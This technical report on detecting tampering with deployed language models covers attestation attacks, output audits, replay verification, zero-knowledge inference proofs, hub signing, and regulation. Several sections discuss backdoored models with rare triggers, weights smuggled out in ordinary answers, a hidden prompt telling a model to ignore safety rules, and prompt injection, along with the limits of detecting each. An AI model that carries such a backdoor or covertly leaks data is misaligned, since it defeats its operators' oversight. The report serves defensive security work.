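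An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a report containing any measurement and any weight digest, even for a machine with no protection. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, which depends on the confidential VM. The attack on the CPU therefore undermines both reports in the hospital's check.

AMD and Intel replied that their products aren't meant to resist physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that the company plans no fix. The researchers suggested software changes, but these would probably be expensive. At the time, there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside a laboratory.

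Unlike TEE.fail, which observes memory traffic, DDRop changes what the processor reads. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small device that drops some writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. The encryption doesn't detect this because old data still decrypts correctly. The parts cost $159, and installing the device takes minutes. After that, an attacker who controls the host can carry out the rest of the attack through software.

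On Intel TDX, the team used DDRop for two attacks. In the first, they turned on debugging in someone else's VM, with a 50% chance of success at each attempt, and copied its memory. They then restored the original settings, so the VM's attestation looked normal afterwards. A stronger integrity mode, which is not the default, would prevent this attack but not the second. In the second, they started their own VM with software of their choice and gave it the launch measurement of a trusted VM. The processor then signed a valid report with the false measurement. In the hospital's check, the altered program with measurement c25e… would appear as 4d7a… and could report e41b… for any model.

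De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD about DDRop before publishing it. Both companies had previously said that attacks using a physical device are out of scope, and Intel had said so about a different attack that replays old data from memory. The researchers object that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can open the server. They are right that the exclusion leaves a gap in the protection promised to customers, even if the chipmakers have documented it.

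Mior, an attack on AMD SEV-SNP made public in November 2026, does not require opening the server. *Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only, but the attacker needs a plug-in device such as a graphics card, which an AI server normally has. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. The attack interferes with the table that records who may use each part of memory, so some of the table's protections are never set up.

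The Mior team could then read and change a confidential VM's memory, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. Separately, they gave a malicious VM the measurement of a harmless one. Changing memory matters especially here because an attacker could alter the weights or serving code after the start-up hash. The team tested only one processor, an AMD Zen 5, but thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected.

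AMD treats software attacks differently from physical ones. It listed a firmware fix for Mior dated 12 August and planned to give server makers a further update in December. It also accepted that an earlier attack from the same research group was in scope (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026, *BreakFAST*). These fixes help only if server operators install them and verifiers require them. An attestation report identifies the version of the processor's security firmware, so the hospital can refuse a server running an old one.

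Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, had already forged AMD reports earlier in the year with a different software attack from Mior's. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, also reports critical flaws in Intel's TDX software in November. A list of acceptable firmware versions therefore needs frequent updates.

Skyfall, published in the same week as Mior, lets an attacker who controls only the hypervisor read secrets from AMD confidential VMs. It doesn't forge measurements directly, but in one test the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key. If a system keeps its own signing key in the TEE, a similar attack might let an attacker steal that key and sign false claims about which model gave an answer.

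### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

A hospital can also receive a true report and still send its data to an attacker. Attested TLS is a common way to combine attestation with the encrypted connections used on the web. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert such a connection. The hospital would check the report of a legitimate server but encrypt its data for a malicious one. The attacker doesn't have to forge anything or break into the legitimate server.

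The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects products including Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages. The IETF group writing the standard for these connections is adding formal verification, which uses mathematical proofs to check a protocol's design.

WCM tries to prevent relaying by having the runtime generate a key pair and include the public key in its attestation. The broker encrypts the model's key so that only the matching private key can decrypt it. Someone who relays another machine's report then gets a key they can't decrypt. This seems sound as long as the private key stays in the TEE, but after seven other methods failed, it deserves a formal analysis too.

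The attacks on attestation need different kinds of access:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What goes wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access to a server | Stolen keys can sign false reports, including for GPU attestation | Intel and AMD call it out of scope |
| Relay, July 2026 | A diverted connection and a malicious machine | A genuine report for one server hides a connection to another | The standards group is adding formal verification |
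| DDRop, September 2026 | Brief physical access, then control of the host | False launch measurement on Intel TDX | Out of scope by earlier statements |
| Mior, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card | False launch measurement and altered memory on AMD | Firmware fixes, some due in December |

### Which tamperers does attestation still stop?

Attestation works well against someone who can change the model's files but not the server's hardware or firmware. This includes an intruder in the storage system, a model hub that delivers the wrong weights, and an employee who installs an unapproved version. None of them can make the approved program report the hash e41b… for different weights, provided the program hashes the copy it uses.

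A TEE also makes tampering much harder for an intruder who has taken over the host's operating system, for example with GPUThor. Without a TEE, that intruder can overwrite the model in memory. With one, they need a flaw in the TEE or in the program inside it. On AMD, they also need control of the BIOS to use the known software flaws that allow tampering. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to gain that control on some servers, so it is important to install the firmware updates.

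The cloud company is harder to defend against. It controls the BIOS and can open its own servers, so attestation can't rule out tampering by a determined company. But with attestation, a single employee can't just run an ordinary command to tamper with the model. Installing a device in a data centre takes physical access, and others could find the device.

Guards at the data centre don't help if the attacker uses a different machine. A key stolen from any genuine processor can sign reports that pass the certificate check, and DDRop produces a false measurement for a VM that the attacker starts. An attacker could buy a server, tamper with it at home, and try to get the hospital's requests sent there. If the certificates identify individual chips, the hospital can reduce this risk by accepting only processors that the cloud company has registered as its own.

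This is a particular problem for WCM, which is meant for models that run on the customer's own servers. The maker wants to keep the weights from the customer, who has unlimited physical access to those servers. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the hardware. A maker who would suffer badly from a leak shouldn't rely on attestation alone to keep the customer from decrypting the weights.

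## Can a changed model be detected from its outputs?

Many AI services send the customer only text. Suppose the hospital's provider offers no hardware attestation. The hospital can send prompts to what the provider calls `tiny-model` and read the answers, but the provider might be running a smaller model to save money, or an intruder might have altered the weights.

Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models' answers usually included their family name and developer, but fewer than 5% of answers about size or quantisation were correct. A system prompt stating that the model was LLaMA often changed even the name in the answer. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either. The team sent 100 questions to several services and to its own copies of the same models, with random word choice turned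 off, and the outputs never matched exactly.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A two-sample test allows for such variation. The hospital collects many answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. One common measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD² = similarity within set 1 + similarity within set 2 − 2 × similarity between the sets

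Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit", and two answers have similarity 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy returns "apple" 70% of the time and "pear" 30%, while the service returns each half the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.58, two from the service with probability 0.5, and one from each also with probability 0.5. MMD² is therefore 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. Identical models would give 0. For longer answers, the test counts the positions where both answers have the same token.

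With a limited number of answers, even identical models give a value slightly different from 0. The tester therefore mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large as the real one. If this happens less than 5% of the time, the test flags a difference.

Cai and colleagues found that tests on text could recognise a completely different model but were poor at detecting quantised copies. In earlier research, a trained classifier could tell different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models of the same family about 80% of the time. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. Quantising a model rounds its weights, which changes the probability of each word only slightly, so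 the copy keeps the original's style and most of its knowledge. Benchmarks didn't separate them well either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test, and an 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

The MMD test did better with large models than with small ones. With small models, it usually detected the quantised copy in fewer than 20% of trials. A provider can also use the quantised copy for only some requests. When the copy handled 20% of requests, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate.

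The formula explains why. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this "dilution" and describes the service's answers as a mixture:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

where P is the genuine model's distribution of answers, R is the substitute's, and ε is the share of requests that the substitute handles. Mixing multiplies MMD² by ε². At 20% substitution, only 4% of the original signal is left, and at 10% only 1%.

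Log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote, give a stronger signal. Cai and colleagues found that they can reveal even quantisation, but they also vary between GPUs and software versions, and some large providers don't return them.

### A test with 100 ordinary questions

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, get more information from each request. Their test works like this:

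1. Send 100 ordinary user prompts to the service, once each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with a trusted copy.
3. Score every answer by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely next words each of its words was, taking the average logarithm of those positions.
4. For each prompt, find where the service's answer ranks among the 100 trusted ones.

If the service runs the same model, its answer is another random draw from that model and is equally likely to land at any rank. Over 100 prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly. If too many are near the top, the bottom or the middle, the models differ. The prompts look like normal traffic, so a dishonest provider can't easily recognise the test and send those requests to the genuine model.

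The team measured statistical power, the share of 500 trials in which the test raised an alarm. The table gives the average power over all substitution rates from 0% to 100%, with 100 requests to the service per trial. A useless test would score about 0.05.

| Change | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 |
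| 8-bit copies of the same three models | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hidden prompt that tells Gemma or Mistral to ignore safety rules | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

The rank test is therefore good at detecting a hidden prompt that changes every answer, but nearly useless for detecting 8-bit rounding. It did detect fine-tuning after a single pass over 500 examples.

On real services, the MMD test flagged Llama 3.2 3B at two providers in 96% and 99% of trials. The answers differed from the reference, but the cause could have been a different prompt template or an undisclosed setting rather than a substitute model. The test also flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial, because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, it flagged the model in only 21% of trials.

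Newer audits are better at tolerating harmless differences. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, costing cents, while keeping false alarms within the set limit on all 26 honest services tested. These tests need the model's weights, which customers of a closed model don't have. For customers who buy access through a reseller, *KBF* (2026) instead uses the maker's official service as the reference. It picks questions that the genuine model answers consistently and, where possible, a cheaper model answers differently. It caught all 155 substitutions tried across 16 services, with no false alarms in 16 control tests.

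These audits look for providers who cheat to save money. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* leaves out changes to settings such as temperature because they don't increase the provider's profit. Someone who plants a backdoor has a different motive and can leave ordinary answers almost unchanged.

### Recomputing individual answers

A verifier who has the weights can check a particular answer instead of comparing averages. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a replay system for companies that want to check their own servers. They were worried about an intruder who steals a model by hiding its weights in ordinary-looking answers, a few bits at a time. To do that, the intruder has to choose words that the model wouldn't have chosen, so the same check can also reveal altered weights or a bug. It has five steps:

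1. A gateway logs every prompt and answer, with the model version and the random seed.
2. An isolated verification server picks a secret random sample from the log.
3. It feeds each prompt and its answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which gives a score for every possible token at every position.
4. It uses the seed to work out which token the model should have chosen at each position.
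5. It reports large differences to the security team.

Reading a finished answer in one pass is usually at least three to five times as efficient as generating it. It also prevents one harmless difference from invalidating the rest of the comparison, because the verifier always continues from the text the customer received.

The seed matters because random choice would otherwise hide most changes. Many serving programs pick the token with the highest value of

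score + T × g

where T is the temperature, the setting for randomness, and g is a random number that the seed determines. A verifier with the same seed gets the same g for every token, so the choice can differ only if the model's scores do.

The scores differ slightly between machines even when the model is unchanged, because computers round after each addition and GPUs may add numbers in different orders. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) therefore measures how far the verifier's score for the service's token falls below the verifier's highest score. Suppose the verifier's highest score is 7.32, for "pain", and it computes 7.31 for "ache". If the service wrote "ache", the gap is 0.01, which could easily come from rounding. If the service wrote "fine", with a score of 4.10, the gap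 is 3.22, which is much harder to explain by rounding.

The verifier first runs the genuine model on trusted machines, including every type of GPU the service may use, to determine which gaps are normal. It then sets the alarm threshold from those results and averages the gaps over many tokens. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, a 4-bit copy scored higher than the genuine model in more than 99.9% of comparisons. Small changes are harder to detect when the honest machines vary. With a 30-billion-weight Qwen model on two types of GPU, the test did not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

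On the same Qwen model, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that an intruder smuggling out weights would be limited to less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity. Stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one day. The paper gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, with a rate below 10⁻² in the abstract and 10⁻²%, a hundred times lower, in its list of contributions.

A hospital could do some of this itself if `tiny-model` has public weights. It can ask the service to turn off random choice, which removes the need for a seed, and check the answers against its own copy. Karvonen and colleagues did this with several providers of Llama 3.1 8B. But replay uses the logged prompt, so if an intruder edits the provider's system prompt and the log records the edited version, the trusted copy will produce the same altered answer. The provider therefore also has to compare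 the prompt with an approved version.

### Proofs that don't reveal the weights

With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital can check an answer without having the weights or trusting special hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, the provider then proves this statement:

> There are weights that match the commitment and, with this prompt and random seed, make the declared model produce this answer.

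Checking the proof can be much faster than computing the answer, because random tests easily expose errors in arithmetic. Suppose a server claims that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. Anyone can pick a random list of numbers r and check whether A(Br) = Cr, which takes much less work than multiplying A and B again. If C is wrong, the check almost always fails. Real proof systems use more elaborate tests of this kind and link them to the commitment, so the hospital never needs to see the matrices.

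The main problem is the time needed to generate a proof. *DiFR* cites a time of 803 seconds for zkLLM, a system from 2024, to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-weight model. According to *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), another system running on 32 processor threads took almost nine minutes to prove 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards.

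Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents one for models with public weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces the other, FlashProve, which keeps the weights secret. The overhead figure for FlashProve below comes from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and the other FlashProve figures come from Solberg.

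| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 texts |
| Time compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times as long | 70 to 95 times as long |
| Size of one proof | 135 MiB | 18.8 MB |
| What it checks | The whole answer, including random choices | One token by default |
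| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

A Sable proof of a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The price is too high for most chat messages but affordable for an audit. If a provider proved a random 1% of answers at 50 times the normal cost, total computing costs would rise by about half. A provider who had altered one of those answers couldn't produce a valid proof for it later.

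The provider must also serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding isn't repeatable enough for an exact proof. In Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely next word matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on a knowledge test and a mathematics test.

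Keeping the weights secret brings its own problems. Sable's proofs reveal a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model. FlashProve's commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, has no such limit but needs about 32 bytes of storage per weight, or almost 13 terabytes for a model the size of Maverick.

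### Valid proofs for a hollow model

A proof shows that an answer came from the committed weights, but those weights may not be what the customer expects. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a provider can commit to a small model disguised as a large one.

Each layer of a typical language model computes a correction and adds it to its input:

output = input + correction

If all the weights that produce a layer's correction are zero, the layer's output equals its input. A provider with a 6-layer model can therefore add six such layers and declare a 12-layer model. The provider can also double the declared width by storing two copies of every internal number and using only one of them for the final result. Gong and colleagues call the added weights "ghost weights". The provider runs only the small model to answer customers, then fills in the missing steps if someone asks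 for a proof. The proof is valid because the larger model would give the same answer.

They tested this with a 6-layer model that they declared as one with 12 layers and twice the width.

| | Small model run honestly | Small model declared as large | Large model run honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to generate a token | 1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Time to make a proof | 1 | 4.81 | 4.74 |
| Size of the proof | 45.6 KB | 88.3 KB | 88.3 KB |

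The hollow model's proofs passed and looked like the large model's. Requiring non-zero weights wouldn't solve the problem, since other ghost weights might have the same effect.

The attack works only when the weights are private and no independent party has checked the commitment, since anyone can compute the commitment from public weight files. For private weights, Ada's company could sign a claim that a particular commitment belongs to the model with digest e41b…. This would prevent a cloud provider from substituting a hollow model, but Ada's company could still exaggerate the size of its own. The paper's reviewers doubted that exaggerating would be worthwhile, because customers judge a model mostly by its answers. A small exaggeration would save the company little, and customers might notice a large one.

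The more serious problem for detecting tampering is that an attacker could alter the weights before the provider commits to them. Every later proof would then be valid, even for answers that a backdoor had changed.

### One altered answer in a million

Suppose an intruder gives `tiny-model` a backdoor that changes the answer to one ordinary request in a million. If the hospital sends 10,000 random requests, the chance that at least one triggers the backdoor is

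1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

The hospital would need to send about three million requests to have a 95% chance of receiving an altered answer. It would also have to recognise that answer, and a test that compares averages wouldn't detect one among millions. If the trigger is a secret phrase that no ordinary customer would type, random requests will practically never contain it.

Replay has a better chance of detecting the change because it samples real traffic, including the intruder's own requests. If a service handles ten million requests a day, about ten get an altered answer. Replaying 1% of the traffic has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them on a given day, and about a 95% chance over a month. But if the intruder uses the backdoor only once, the chance is 1%.

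| Test | A different model | A quantised copy | A rare backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank test, 100 requests | Usually | 4-bit sometimes, 8-bit hardly ever | Almost never |
| Replay of a sample | Yes | 4-bit within about 300 tokens | Only if the sample includes an altered answer |
| Proof of every complete answer | Yes, if someone trustworthy has checked the commitment | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, unless it was there before the commitment |
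| Digest of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone added it after signing |

A single digest comparison reveals the backdoor, even if nobody has ever used the trigger. The other tests also depend on digests or signatures to show that the reference copy or the commitment is genuine. If the hospital compared the service with a copy that had the same backdoor, the service would pass every test.

The hospital can't compute the digest of weights on someone else's server, and without attestation it has to trust the digest the provider reports. Output tests are most useful in this situation. They can expose a provider who routinely serves a cheaper model, but passing them is weak evidence that nobody has made a small, targeted change.

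## Which organisations do this, and what do laws and guidance ask for?

Several organisations now sign the models they publish, but they mostly leave the checking to whoever downloads them. Apple goes further on its own servers, where it controls the hardware, the software and the devices that send requests.

### Nvidia's catalogue and Kaggle

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It uses the OMS format and says it is the first major model hub to offer signatures. Signed models have a "Signed" badge on the website. To check one, a user downloads the model, its signature and Nvidia's certificate, then runs the open-source verification program.

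Nvidia signs each model just before publishing it, so the signature wouldn't reveal whether someone had already swapped the files on an internal server. One of the signed models is a 131 GB copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Nvidia's signature shows that the files came from Nvidia, but the user still has to trust that Nvidia started with the right weights.

Users following the instructions also fetch the certificate from Nvidia's catalogue server. Someone who controlled that server could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and verification would still succeed. Users can reduce this risk by saving the certificate the first time and checking later downloads against the saved copy.

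Kaggle is Google's site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes model signing on Kaggle as both "integrated" and an "experiment", so it isn't clear how many Kaggle models have signatures. In the prototype, authors upload a model as usual. Kaggle vouches for the author's identity, gets a short-lived Sigstore certificate, signs the model and displays its status.

This is convenient for authors, who don't have to learn any new tools. However, Kaggle both signs the model and acts as the login service that confirms who the author is. An intruder with control of Kaggle could therefore sign an altered model in any author's name. The false signature would appear in Sigstore's transparency log, but the author would have to look for it. Users can verify a model in a Kaggle notebook or on their own computer, and their own computer is safer if Kaggle might be compromised.

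### Hugging Face and the share of signed models

Hugging Face supports signed Git commits. A commit identifies the state of every file in the repository. It represents large files, such as model weights, by short pointers containing their SHA-256 digests, so a signed commit indirectly covers the weights.

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the website's label to know whether a signature was valid. An intruder who controlled the site could alter a model and also change the label to show its signature as valid.

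*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories (0.21%). Only two verified organisations had any. According to the study, any member of an organisation with write permission can change all of its models, so an attacker needs to take over only one such account.

No one seems to have published a count of OMS signatures on public models, and the 2023 figure can't be used instead because it covers a different kind of signature. A model's maker can upload an OMS signature to Hugging Face as an ordinary file, and users can check it without relying on the site's label.

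Arif and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that model makers on open hubs rarely sign the whole bundle, because they expect users to edit templates and configuration files. An OMS signature covers those files by default, so verification fails after a user edits the template. The user then needs to sign the edited version, or at least record its digest, instead of turning the check off.

### Red Hat and Microsoft

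Red Hat's *Implement Model Signing and Security Process* is an undated work item for signing the models that the company packages for customers. It requires the team to define how to verify the signatures, but lists "runtime model integrity checks" as out of scope. That list is marked as provisional and concerns one project, so it isn't evidence of a company-wide policy. Red Hat also documents Keylime for monitoring running servers.

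Microsoft scans the highest-visibility models it hosts for malware, known vulnerabilities, backdoors and signs of "tampering or corruption" in their layers. It scans them before release, so customers need another method to detect later changes.

| Organisation | Signing | Check at load | Check during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's NGC catalogue | All models that Nvidia publishes | The user can run a command | Left to the user |
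| Kaggle | Automatic at upload, in a prototype | The site checks its copy, and users can check theirs | Left to the user |
| Hugging Face | Optional, for each commit | The site shows whether the commit's signature is valid | Left to the user |
| Red Hat's packaged models | Planned in the work item | Method to be defined | Out of scope in the work item |

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

An iPhone can run small AI models itself, but it sends harder requests to larger models on Apple's servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024 before the service launched, explains how a phone decides which servers to trust. The main aim is to keep users' data private, even from Apple's staff, but the same design also protects against tampering:

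1. Apple records the measurements of each release of the server software in a public transparency log.
2. A server starts with secure boot. Its Secure Enclave, an isolated security processor, loads a signed list of the programs that may run, and nobody can change the list while the server is running.
3. The phone asks for available servers and receives a small selection.
4. It checks each server's certificate and compares the attested measurements with the releases in the log.
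5. It encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it.

An intruder could redirect the request to a server with unlisted software, but that server couldn't decrypt it.

Model files get the same integrity protection as the Signed System Volume, which holds the operating system's files on a Mac. This protection checks data as the system reads it from disk, much like dm-verity. The servers have no remote shell or debugging tools, so someone with a stolen staff password can't log in and overwrite the weights in memory. Unlike repeatedly hashing the weights, this approach prevents many changes, but it wouldn't detect one made through a flaw in the approved software.

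Apple promised to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of its log entry, or sooner if an update replaces it. Researchers can then compare the image with the logged measurements, but a phone might use the release for almost three months before they can inspect it. If Apple released malicious software, the log would keep evidence that Apple couldn't remove unnoticed, but it wouldn't prevent the release. Researchers get only part of the source code, so finding a well-hidden backdoor would take a lot of work.

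Apple plans for attackers who have physical access to a server, which Intel and AMD treat as out of scope for their TEEs. It takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when servers arrive at the data centre. A relay run by an outside company hides each user's internet address, so an attacker who has compromised one server can't easily direct a particular person's requests to it. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of the controls over the system that provisions these servers.

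The service has changed since 2024. Stan (2026) reports in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that the new Siri uses a custom version of Google's Gemini and runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The 2024 design depends on Apple's own chips, so its guarantees don't automatically apply to Nvidia hardware.

Meta's Private Processing, announced in 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, has a similar structure. The phone checks a server's attestation against a list of approved software kept by an outside company, and a relay hides the user's address. But Meta's confidential VMs and GPUs run on other companies' chips, so Meta depends on those companies to fix vulnerabilities in their TEEs. The relay flaw in attested TLS also affected this system.

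### Microsoft's advice for edge AI

Edge AI runs on or near the device where the data comes from, for example in a factory, shop or hospital. The customer owns the machine, so the model's maker can't rely on a cloud company to protect the model.

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends two checks before a machine receives weights, keys or data. Hardware attestation must show that the machine runs approved software, and provenance records must show that the model and related files came from a trusted build. Both checks are needed because an approved machine could still load a poisoned model, and a genuine model could still run on a compromised machine.

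A machine can change after it passes the check, so Microsoft describes the release of sensitive files as a "renewable lease", which expires when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. As with the signed claims in Duddu and He's system, a renewal that reuses the weight digest from start-up would miss later changes in memory.

Microsoft doesn't recommend a length for the lease. A one-hour lease would quickly cut off an altered machine, but it would also stop a factory's model whenever the connection to an outside verifier failed for an hour. Sites that are often offline need their own verifier, and Microsoft advises them to postpone risky operations that the local hardware can't protect.

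The guidance also covers what a model can do if tampering goes undetected. A separate program should decide which of the model's proposed actions to allow. For example, if a support assistant proposes refunds, the program could reject any over $50. Someone who altered the weights could then get improper refunds approved, but none over $50. This also helps against prompt injection, where text the model reads contains malicious instructions. A signature can't prevent that, because a document from a known source can still mislead the model.

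### What frontier developers say about their own weights

The companies with the most capable models keep most of their weights secret, so customers can't hash them. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it described measures such as requiring two people to authorise access to weights, allowing only approved programs on staff computers, and limiting outgoing traffic. OpenAI proposed in 2024 that weights stay encrypted until they reach a GPU that has passed attestation.

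These statements are mainly about theft. The same controls also make weights harder to alter, but they don't let a customer confirm which weights produced an answer. Anthropic's FlashProve prototype could do that, but it would require a lot of computation.

### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its requirements for protecting weights start on 1 January 2028. Large frontier developers must then publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". A developer counts as large if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

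In *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, Nee describes the duty as protection against "theft, tampering and unauthorized access", starting in 2027. This description is broader than the Act's wording, and the date is earlier than the Act's.

The Act doesn't define "unreleased". It might mean weights that the public can't download, which would include those of most models that companies sell as online services. It might instead mean only models that nobody outside the company can use yet. The duty would then end when a model goes into service, which is when runtime checks become useful.

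Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours. Unauthorised modification of weights counts as one if it causes death or bodily injury. Tampering with a deployed model that injures nobody would therefore not meet this part of the definition.

Illinois's law follows the same template as California's and New York's but adds a yearly independent audit starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each further violation. If a developer promised in its framework to verify weights every hour, those checks would be enforceable, but the law doesn't require developers to make that promise.

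### The European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" (European Commission, *Article 15*), which clearly includes tampering with a model. Systems also need an appropriate level of cybersecurity "throughout their lifecycle", so a company that checked a signature only once might struggle to show that it complied. But the article doesn't specify a method and requires only measures that suit the circumstances and risks.

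The European Union postponed these requirements in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring people and pricing health insurance. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, distinguish Article 15, which covers high-risk AI systems, from Article 55, which requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model has its own duties under Article 15, whatever the model's maker does.

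The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, sets more specific requirements. Digital products must protect stored data, programs and configuration from unauthorised changes, and report corruption. A high-risk AI system that meets that law's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. Manufacturers could use signed manifests and checks on each read as part of their evidence of compliance, although neither law requires these tools.

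### Guidance that names signatures

Voluntary guidance is more explicit about methods. The May 2025 guidance on AI data security from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies recommends digital signatures, but mainly for data. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), an earlier guide from the NSA and agencies in allied countries, also covers models. It recommends using hashes and signatures to confirm where files came from and that they are intact, and validating an AI system "before and during use". It doesn't describe how to check weights in GPU memory.

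*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the American research institute RAND, lists six controls for the weights of deployed models, covering access, encryption and secure storage. In an appendix, RAND also recommends that organisations "regularly verify and validate the integrity of model weights" using "hashing, checksums, and digital signatures".

A company that followed only the short list could miss an altered file. RAND lists encryption as a way to maintain integrity, but not every encryption method reveals a change. "Regularly" also sets no interval, so the company could check once a year or once an hour.

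| Source | Binding? | Names signatures? | Names checks during operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Yes, for large frontier developers | No, only "unauthorized modification" | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems | No, only attempts to "alter" a system | No, but covers the whole lifecycle |
| US and allied agencies | No | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| RAND | No | Yes, in the appendix | "Regularly", with no interval |

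### A plan for a mid-sized organisation

Suppose a health insurer with 500 employees uses the 131 GB copy of Llama 3.1 from Nvidia's catalogue to draft replies to customers. It owns four servers, and nobody outside the company runs programs on them. The plan below starts with the steps that detect the most for the least work. The computing figures come from measurements and estimates in earlier sections, and the staff times are rough guesses for one experienced engineer.

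| Step | What it detects | Computing cost | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List every part of the deployed bundle and who can change it | Parts that nobody is checking | None | 2 days |
| 2. Verify Nvidia's signature at download, scan the files and record their digests | Files that someone swapped or damaged after Nvidia signed them | About 7 minutes per release on one processor core | 1 day |
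| 3. Sign the whole bundle, including prompts, adapters and the container's digest | Unapproved changes to any part | Seconds for most changes | 8 days |
| 4. Turn on fs-verity and compare digests at every start | Changes to the model's files on disk | About 1 GB of storage per server, and hashing during loading | 5 days |
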